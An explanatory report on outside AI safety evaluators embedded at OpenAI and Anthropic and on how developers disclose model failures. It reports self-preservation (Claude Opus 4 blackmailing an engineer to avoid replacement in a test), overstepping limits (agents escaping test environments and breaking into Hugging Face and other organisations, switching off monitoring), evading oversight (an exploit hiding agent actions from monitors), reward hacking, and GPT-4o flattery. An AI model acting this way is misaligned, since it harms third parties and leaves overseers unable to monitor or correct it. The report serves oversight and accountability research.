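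OpenAI had already tried a small version of the arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, though they had an escort and used devices that stayed in the building. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

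OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether anything had been removed.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a different weakness. The evaluators had access to the records but too little time to read them all. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site, spread over three visits. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

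### Competing lists of conditions

Amodei made his pledge on 12 September, and Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it. The phrase "employee-like access" could be interpreted in many ways, because a senior risk analyst and a new engineer can see very different things.

Six days later a group of evaluators and academics tried to pin it down. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked every frontier developer to embed evaluators on at least five conditions:

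- Evaluators should be independent. The developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another and with the company.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be able to speak directly to the board. The developer may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
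- Developers should not punish evaluators for unflattering findings. This calls for protection against lawsuits and for funding that will survive a quarrel.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior staff who do comparable work, including private conversations with employees. Customers' data is an exception.

The signatories wanted conditions like these to be standardised and enforced, and gave AEF-1, the forum's own standard, as an example. METR, Transluce and SecureBio had already begun using it. All three are evaluators, and evaluators can't impose a standard on a developer that refuses it. But they can report their working conditions in the same format each time, so that readers can compare different developers' terms. SecureBio did something like this when it disclosed that it had four days to test OpenAI's Astra model.

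OpenAI published a list of its own on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the list named four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that the developer should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Google's Project Zero also allows time for a fix, but it sets the deadline itself.

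A third proposal, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), came from one of the evaluators. Under this proposal, the evaluator tests whether a specific safety claim made by the developer is true. Within three weeks of the pledge, a coalition, a developer and an evaluator had each described how embedded evaluation should work. With no shared standard, each company could choose the version that suited it.

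### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to his account in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company told him orally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He wrote that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

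Balesni wrote that he heard a similar explanation, that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang thought the remaining staff would conclude that they too could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

OpenAI gave a different account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), saying that the three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside organisation. The three had written to OpenAI's safety leadership to urge it to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open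 discussion with them. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations.

Outsiders can't verify either account because the evidence that would settle the matter is in OpenAI's internal records. A company that gives outside evaluators access needs rules about confidential information, and safety researchers can break those rules like anyone else. But safety researchers can also be inconvenient to the company, and confidentiality rules are easy to enforce selectively.

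Embedded evaluation may suffer whichever account is true. Much of its value comes from employees mentioning things an evaluator would not have known to ask about. If staff can't tell which conversations are safe, they will probably have fewer of them. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI went on to sign a new agreement with METR in November, though for a narrower study than METR had proposed.

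### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic announced its own terms on 15 October. Six METR researchers have the highest of its three levels of access, which no other evaluator received, and SecureBio has the lowest. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a middle level, at which evaluators receive more information than SecureBio does and can publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.

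A system with levels has practical advantages, since a small biology group, for example, may not want an office in San Francisco or the security rules that come with one. But Anthropic, which has the most demanding programme, controls publication at the entry level. A rival could copy only that level and still say accurately that it works with outside evaluators as Anthropic does.

Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison works against Anthropic. He says large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, while six people with an employee's access also face an employee's volume of documents and would spend most of their time keeping up. The comparison is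 also flawed because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

More people would not be enough without the right skills. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, argued that the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as access, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. (Her own company was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.)

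Anthropic had also taken on the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Accenture can supply far more people than METR can, which partly answers Krell's objection. Accenture is also a business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year deal that included a joint business group and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff.

The signatories of the September letter wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer, and this deal looks significant. Anthropic's stated criterion is looser, that its evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. Accenture could probably meet that criterion because it is too large to depend on one AI developer. But it sells services built on Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe would presumably hurt those sales. Accounting firms have had this conflict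 of interest for decades, since the same firm could audit a company and sell it advice.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. Three were already known for their work on AI safety: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. The fourth, Goodfire, makes tools for analysing what happens inside a model as it runs.

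Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs.

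The table sets the two companies' terms against the conditions in the September letter.

| | The letter's conditions | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, serious incidents, and the company's training, deployment and safeguard practices | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | An agreed topic for each assessor |
| Duration | None specified; AEF-1 often calls for at least 20 business days | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
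| Staff and internal messages | Private talks with relevant staff; the same systems as senior risk staff | Internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's risk teams; Anthropic encourages staff to share information | For Apollo, staff whom OpenAI has approved; no assessor has Slack, according to a critic |
| Publication and redaction | Full editorial control; narrow, temporary redactions | No veto; redaction of defined categories, but of anything non-public in the November report | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information |
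| Funding | No payment that depends on findings; protection from retaliation | Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI provides computing power and workspace |
| Commercial ties | No ownership or other significant business | METR is a nonprofit, but Accenture, another evaluator, is a business partner | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |

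OpenAI does better than Anthropic on one of the letter's conditions. It engaged four organisations with different specialities, while Anthropic had only METR at its highest level. Transluce's six weeks also exceed the 20 business days in AEF-1, even allowing for Christmas.

The companies differ most on scope. METR can study Anthropic's safety practices as well as its models. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of OpenAI's four pilots covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The pilots are evaluations, not audits, even though the assessors have desks inside the company. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the study would be narrower than the survey METR had proposed in October.

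The narrow scope reflects Apollo's approach as well as OpenAI's choices. Apollo had recommended testing specific claims before it announced its own agreement, and its four questions fit that approach. Evidence can contradict a specific claim such as "Training did not reward subversion", whereas a general safety review may produce only general remarks. But a developer that helps choose which claims to test can keep the doubtful ones off the list.

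OpenAI also selects which of its staff Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo could look for evidence in the records it can see or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If Apollo found no evidence and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the engineer said.

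One argument for this rule is that employees can be mistaken, and a published rumour could do unfair damage. But the rule also lets OpenAI know that someone has talked, which employees may fear after three recent dismissals.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another restriction. Transluce may publish results only about released models, even though it will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, including that model's raw reasoning. Apollo had argued for embedding largely because the worst problems can appear in unreleased models, but the public will learn nothing directly about those from this pilot. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also complain to the committee about access or redactions. This is close to the direct channel to the board that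 the letter's signatories wanted.

### Redaction in practice

As written, OpenAI's redaction right is much broader than Anthropic's. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and any other non-public information, while Anthropic listed in October a few categories it may redact. The first large report from METR's new work at Anthropic makes the difference look smaller in practice.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the account of how fast its research was speeding up. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. The redactions show how much a developer may want to remove when a study concerns the core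 of its business. They don't show that Anthropic broke its October terms, because an older agreement may have governed this assessment.

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Apollo calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights, and both Apollo and Transluce have them at OpenAI. OpenAI also agreed not to request a redaction from Apollo simply because a finding was unfavourable.

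These rights let readers know when a developer has withheld evidence and roughly how much that evidence matters. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement of it, and METR was unsure how to interpret much of what it saw.

This was an improvement on OpenAI's recent practice. Over the summer, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions, but by November Apollo and Transluce could explain how redactions had affected their conclusions.

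### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many AI safety researchers thought it had not. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to take back quietly. Mother Jones made a broader complaint, that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor and had the final say on much of what they would investigate. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

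Some of these critics have a grievance or a lawsuit. But the most telling comment comes from Transluce, an evaluator that accepted the terms and states that its access "is not comparable to" employee-like access.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. A spokesperson said the company expected to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learned, to help establish good practice for the industry. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

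The reply is correct but incomplete. Anthropic had made the same point about the lack of standards when it brought in Accenture, and a pilot is a sensible way to find out whether outsiders can handle confidential information. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. But a company doesn't need an industry standard to keep its own promise. By November, OpenAI could also copy Anthropic's arrangement with METR and work from the conditions in the letter.

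OpenAI presented the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord requires much less than Altman had pledged in September. Thezvi noticed that OpenAI's announcement did not mention that pledge, and took this as a sign that the company was retreating to the weaker commitment. He was still glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners for valuable work that nobody had forced it to commission.

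OpenAI may still close the gap. The company and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions, but they have not settled the details.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta had some experience of outside evaluation before the autumn. From February 2026, they took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in a METR pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, according to FoxxeLabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative*.

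After Amodei's pledge, the AI Evaluator Forum letter cited public statements by executives including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as calls for embedded evaluation. Google, Meta and xAI then signed the White House accord.

Endorsing an idea in a social media post commits a company to almost nothing, and the accord is vague about audits. A contract with a named evaluator and published terms is a much stronger commitment, because outsiders can compare what the evaluator reports with what the company announced. At least two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed such contracts by late November 2026.

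### Did rivals copy the terms or only the name?

Outside testing before release is close to a de facto standard at OpenAI and Anthropic, although the developer still decides how long the testers get. Embedded evaluation has spread less far, but leaders of most of the top American developers endorsed the idea within days. OpenAI responded to Anthropic the same day, whereas it took about three months to publish a safety framework after Anthropic published its own.

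OpenAI copied only some of the terms. It adopted several features that outsiders can see, including respected nonprofits, on-site desks and public reports. It also adopted a less visible one, the right of evaluators to explain what they could not publish. It did not match the open-ended scope or the freer contact with staff, the parts most likely to reveal something the company had not expected. Safety frameworks spread in much the same way.

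METR has the right to explain redactions at Anthropic, and Apollo and Transluce have it at OpenAI. The right probably spread through the evaluators, and its spread probably had little to do with OpenAI imitating Anthropic. Evaluators work with several developers, talk to one another and have begun to report against the same AEF-1 conditions. They can ask each new client for the best term that any of them has won. This professional pressure may spread detailed terms between companies better than competition between chief executives does.

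The evaluators' influence is limited because they need access more than any developer needs a particular evaluator. On 29 September Apollo argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted much less and called the pilot an ambitious first step. That was probably reasonable, since a refusal would have left the public with no report at all and OpenAI could have approached someone else. But because none of the four assessors turned OpenAI down, its only penalty for the narrower terms was bad publicity. A developer would face a more serious penalty if the main evaluators jointly refused to work below a certain minimum, and AEF-1 could provide that minimum.

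It is too early to know how well outside evaluation will hold up when the findings damage the company. Anthropic kept METR on after a critical review in May, then redacted most of the best evidence from its report in November. OpenAI's summer pilot exposed real flaws and the company signed up for more evaluations, but it had agreed to publish only a summary of the flaws. Transluce's team was due to start at OpenAI in early December and stay for six weeks, so neither its findings nor any redactions OpenAI requests will be public before 2027.

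## Does one company's disclosure of model failures lead others to disclose?

A developer usually learns of its models' failures before any outside evaluator does, and it decides how many to publish. Developers now routinely publish system cards but not incident reports, although several companies published incident reports within weeks of each other in the summer of 2026.

### From model cards to system cards

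System cards grew out of a proposal by nine researchers, most of them at Google. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that anyone releasing a machine-learning model should publish a short document explaining what the model was for, how its makers had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of their examples was a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong far more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

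That format suited a model with a single use. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and its behaviour also depends on the filters and usage rules around it. OpenAI therefore published a "system card" for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic switched from "model card" to OpenAI's term in February 2025, while Google still uses "model card". The documents have also grown. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 ran to about 120 pages and concentrated on dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, which were not the main concern of the 2019 proposal.

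### Two admissions in 2025

That card contained one of the best-known failures a developer has reported about its own model. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a role in a fictional company and emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when it had read that its replacement would share its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and it reported no such behaviour in real use.

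Many headlines left out those qualifications, and the coverage focused on Claude. A month later, Anthropic published a study that tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed as often as Claude Opus 4 did, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so only somewhat less often. Anthropic had in effect disclosed its rivals' failures for them. Any developer can do this to another whose models are on public sale, so a company can't always keep a failure from becoming public by not testing for it.

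On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it flattering them and praising bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It published a short explanation, then a longer one acknowledging that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. The company had released the update anyway because its measurements and trials with users looked good, and it had no specific test for flattery.

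No law required OpenAI to explain any of this. Users had already exposed the failure, so OpenAI was choosing only how much to say about its causes. Outsiders could not otherwise have learned of the testers' doubts, which were also the part of the explanation most useful to a critic. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and PPC Land reports that the complaint quotes the company's April 2025 statement that GPT-4o had become too flattering.

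### Late and missing cards

Several developers released important models in 2025 without an accompanying model or system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a card about three weeks later, which critics said lacked detail. Google explained that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

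Criticism was about the only penalty for a missing model card. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI. Five days after Grok 4 came out, the US Department of Defense gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. The department signed similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the missing card evidently did not deter a large customer from choosing xAI.

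All three companies felt they had to explain themselves or publish something later, which suggests that outsiders had come to expect a card. But if a company can publish its card six weeks after launch without consequence, readers can't rely on having it when they decide whether to use the model.

### The Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI developers on 100 indicators of openness since 2023, covering training data, computing power, risks, usage and other topics. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that it had fallen to about 41.

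IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Of the companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, Mistral dropped 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost two to six points.

Some of the decline comes from changes in how transparency was measured. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) revised its indicators for the first time, made several of them stricter, and added four companies, all of which scored below average. Companies that prepare their own reports also tend to score higher, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to do so fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that did not, so the researchers had to collect their information.

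A few companies did become less open by any measure. AI21 Labs, one of the top three in 2025, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The earlier rise also depended heavily on the researchers' requests. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators for the 2024 edition, when the researchers first asked them for reports. This suggests that a persistent outsider can obtain disclosures that companies do not volunteer, at least for a year.

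Stanford HAI concludes from the wide spread of scores that openness depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, not on industry-wide incentives. But the scores of the largest developers point to some limited influence among them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the table, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. If so, each needs to disclose about as much as the others, and IBM's score of 95 would put no pressure on them because IBM mostly sells to businesses and is not their closest rival.

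The index is also a poor measure of how openly companies disclose model failures, because most of its indicators cover other things. Anthropic scored below 50 in the same year it published the blackmail results.

### The incidents of 2026

In the two months after Hugging Face reported the July break-in, four leading developers acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. Three of them had used the same outside tester, Irregular.

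| Who | What kind of failure | When the company knew | When it told the public | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | An outside AI system broke into its infrastructure | Week of 13 July | 16 July | Its own detection, as the victim |
| OpenAI | Agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face | Early signs in late May and on 27 June; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 21 July | Its own investigation, after the victim's disclosure |
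| Anthropic | Models broke into three organisations' systems | 24 July | 30 July | Its own review, begun because of OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | A model broke into one company's systems | Probably by late July | 5 August | A press report |
| Google | A model entered three companies' systems in May | End of July | 18 September | A press enquiry |
| OpenAI | Models reached non-public data on Australian government sites in June; the case includes the Medicare portal | Unclear | After the Hugging Face disclosure | Unclear |

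Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified itself five days after the disclosure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the security alert that led to OpenAI's investigation to 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for some compromised credentials to be cancelled and found they already had been.

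The Australian case is harder to classify. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cites California's complaint in dating the access to June. ITPro includes the case in a "wave of admissions" that followed the Hugging Face attack. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) says Anthropic also reported a fourth incident in September, after one of its researchers resigned over safety.

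### Did the first disclosures make silence costly?

Anthropic's case is the best evidence that one disclosure can lead to another. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began its review because of OpenAI's announcement. It searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic could have kept the incidents private, but it published its findings three days after notifying the organisations and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

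It also had fairly good news to give, compared with OpenAI. Anthropic listed the differences: it had found the incidents itself, its models had used an internet connection left open by mistake, and the newest of them had stopped on realising that its target was real. A company in that position may gain by speaking early, before someone else tells the story and lumps the two cases together. (Some reporters did so anyway. Nolan (2026) introduced Anthropic's incidents as the second of their kind in a month.)

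Under the unravelling argument, the firm with the best news discloses first, so Google should have been eager to disclose. It said that Gemini had stopped each intrusion after recognising that it had reached a real company, which is better than either rival could claim. But Google waited about seven weeks, until The Wall Street Journal contacted it. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, the company's reasons were that the model had caused no harm and had behaved as it should. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security flaws and report them to the organisation affected.

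Google had told the three companies and the federal authorities about the incidents, but not the public. It knew that three competitors had disclosed similar events publicly, and still didn't think staying silent would do it much harm. It may have been right, since Alphabet's shares rose by a quarter of a per cent in after-hours trading when the story came out.

Each company took longer to disclose than the one before. OpenAI went public one day after connecting its agents to the attack, Anthropic six days after finding its incidents, Meta perhaps a week or so after learning of its own, and Google after seven weeks. If staying silent had been getting riskier, the delays should have shrunk. Four companies are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI had a known victim who was looking for the culprit, but these delays don't support the idea that a custom of prompt disclosure was forming.

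### Did victims and reporters force the rest?

Prompting by victims and reporters explains more of the disclosures in the table than the example of other companies does. Hugging Face's announcement came before OpenAI's. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported Meta's incident, citing unnamed sources, before the company confirmed it. Google was responding to a newspaper. Only Anthropic published its first incidents without being prompted by a victim or reporter.

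OpenAI's record before July also suggests that knowing about a problem is not enough to make a company disclose it. In late May, a team there saw agents getting onto the internet without permission, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI published nothing about these signs at the time, though its staff seem not to have understood how serious they were. The public learned of them only because an investigation into the later attack found them.

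But the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic probably raised the chance that a silent company would be found out, even if they did little to make being found out more damaging. Journalists now had an obvious question to ask every other developer, and employees who knew of a similar case had reason to think it was news. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) pointed out that by mid-September Google was one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed a lapse.

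OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, which found an open internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its supplier Irregular had noticed. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and ETV Bharat reports that Irregular told all the affected developers in late July. Google and Meta may therefore have learned of their own incidents as an indirect result of OpenAI's disclosure. Because Anthropic, Meta and Google shared a supplier, their cases are closer to one fault affecting three customers than to three independent failures.

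Meta then drew on the earlier disclosures when its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". Irregular said much the same in The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026), calling it the issue that Anthropic had already disclosed. Precedent makes a late disclosure easier, because an admission is less embarrassing when two competitors have already made it. It can also lower the standard for what a company discloses. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, described Meta's statement as brief and vague, although Meta promised a full account later.

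After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Two more companies soon disclosed failures, but only after a reporter prompted them. The early disclosures thus led one rival to search its records and publish what it found. They also made it harder for two others to keep their failures secret, but did not persuade them to disclose voluntarily.

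### What the disclosers then faced

Politicians responded to Meta's short confirmation within days. A letter to the company, released by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), called "misconfigurations" unacceptable when so much was at stake and asked for federal rules on testing and disclosure. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. At the end of that month, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission's investigation reportedly began before OpenAI's announcement, so it can't have been a penalty for making it.

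OpenAI attracted the most legal attention. Fifteen states told it to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. California sued in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK notes that these were cases OpenAI had itself reported to his office, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

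OpenAI objected that California had singled it out over a problem that every major developer had found. A lawyer at another company might well conclude that counting fewer incidents and writing less about them is safer. But Bonta also accused OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so the state was using both what the company had admitted and what it had allegedly withheld.

A penalty for disclosing is difficult to separate from a penalty for the failure itself. OpenAI's incident was far more serious than its competitors'. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and broke into OpenAI's own internal systems. Because there was a victim and a police report, investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway, and the company would surely have fared worse if they had caught it hiding the attack. Staying quiet did not protect everyone, either. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии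 подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian trade-press report, mentions a separate suit in which the campaign group Public Citizen and others named Anthropic, Google and SpaceX as well as OpenAI.

The press coverage is a clearer case of a company suffering for its candour. On 26 August OpenAI published a detailed technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own findings. Axios led with the warning signs that OpenAI had missed, which it took from OpenAI's report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, offered readers the main points and what the company still hadn't disclosed. When California sued, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) set the allegations beside OpenAI's own description of the attack as a "warning shot". The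 missed signs were important news and reporters were right to cover them, but Meta's vague statement gave them much less to report.

Disclosure brought OpenAI some goodwill. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there had been no malicious intent and praised the two companies' cooperation. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing. Hugging Face's goodwill was valuable because it was the victim and could sue, but it did not stop the states from acting.

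Suppose that disclosing an incident does a company 10 units of harm, and being exposed after staying silent does 25. Silence then does less harm on average if the chance of exposure is below 40%. If exposure does only 10 units of harm, the same as disclosing, silence is never the worse choice. Google's treatment was closer to the second case, because the coverage criticised its silence but no serious penalty for it followed. Reporters can make exposure more likely, but someone else has to impose penalties that make concealment worse for a company than disclosure.

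### What a useful failure report contains

Other developers mainly need to know whether the same failure could happen to them, so a report has to identify the model, the safeguards that were switched off, the harm done and the conditions that made it possible. It should also give dates showing how long the company took to notice and act. Google did not name the Gemini model involved, so its claim that the model behaved well is hard to apply to other models.

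The number of cases searched matters as much as the number of failures found. Anthropic reported six bad runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Without the total, a reader couldn't tell whether the failure was rare or common, or whether the search was thorough or cursory. This rate covers only security tests in which a model could have reached the internet, not Claude's use in general.

A report on a model failure is most useful when the company looks for causes in its own conduct. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents during training for getting around the limits of their environment. No outsider could have discovered this, and any developer that trains models in a similar way can check for the same problem. However, a plaintiff could also use such a published finding as evidence against the company.

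Readers should be able to separate what happened from the company's interpretation of it. Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, since the models had been told that they had no internet access. That is reasonable, but Anthropic also reported that one model continued after recognising that the systems were real. Because Anthropic included that detail, readers can use it to dispute the company's interpretation. Outside checks also help. Anthropic said it was discussing a review with METR that would include all the transcripts, and Delangue wants the law to require developers to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

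First reports are often wrong or incomplete. OpenAI's original announcement described an attack on Hugging Face. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also used four accounts on other services, and only the August report covered the missed signs from May and June. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure if the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew at each stage. If the company waited for a complete account, other companies might go on running the same faulty tests in the meantime.

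### Protected reporting

Airlines faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

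The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over running it the next year. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the lessons. The FAA will usually waive the fine or suspension for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. The scheme has collected more than two million reports.

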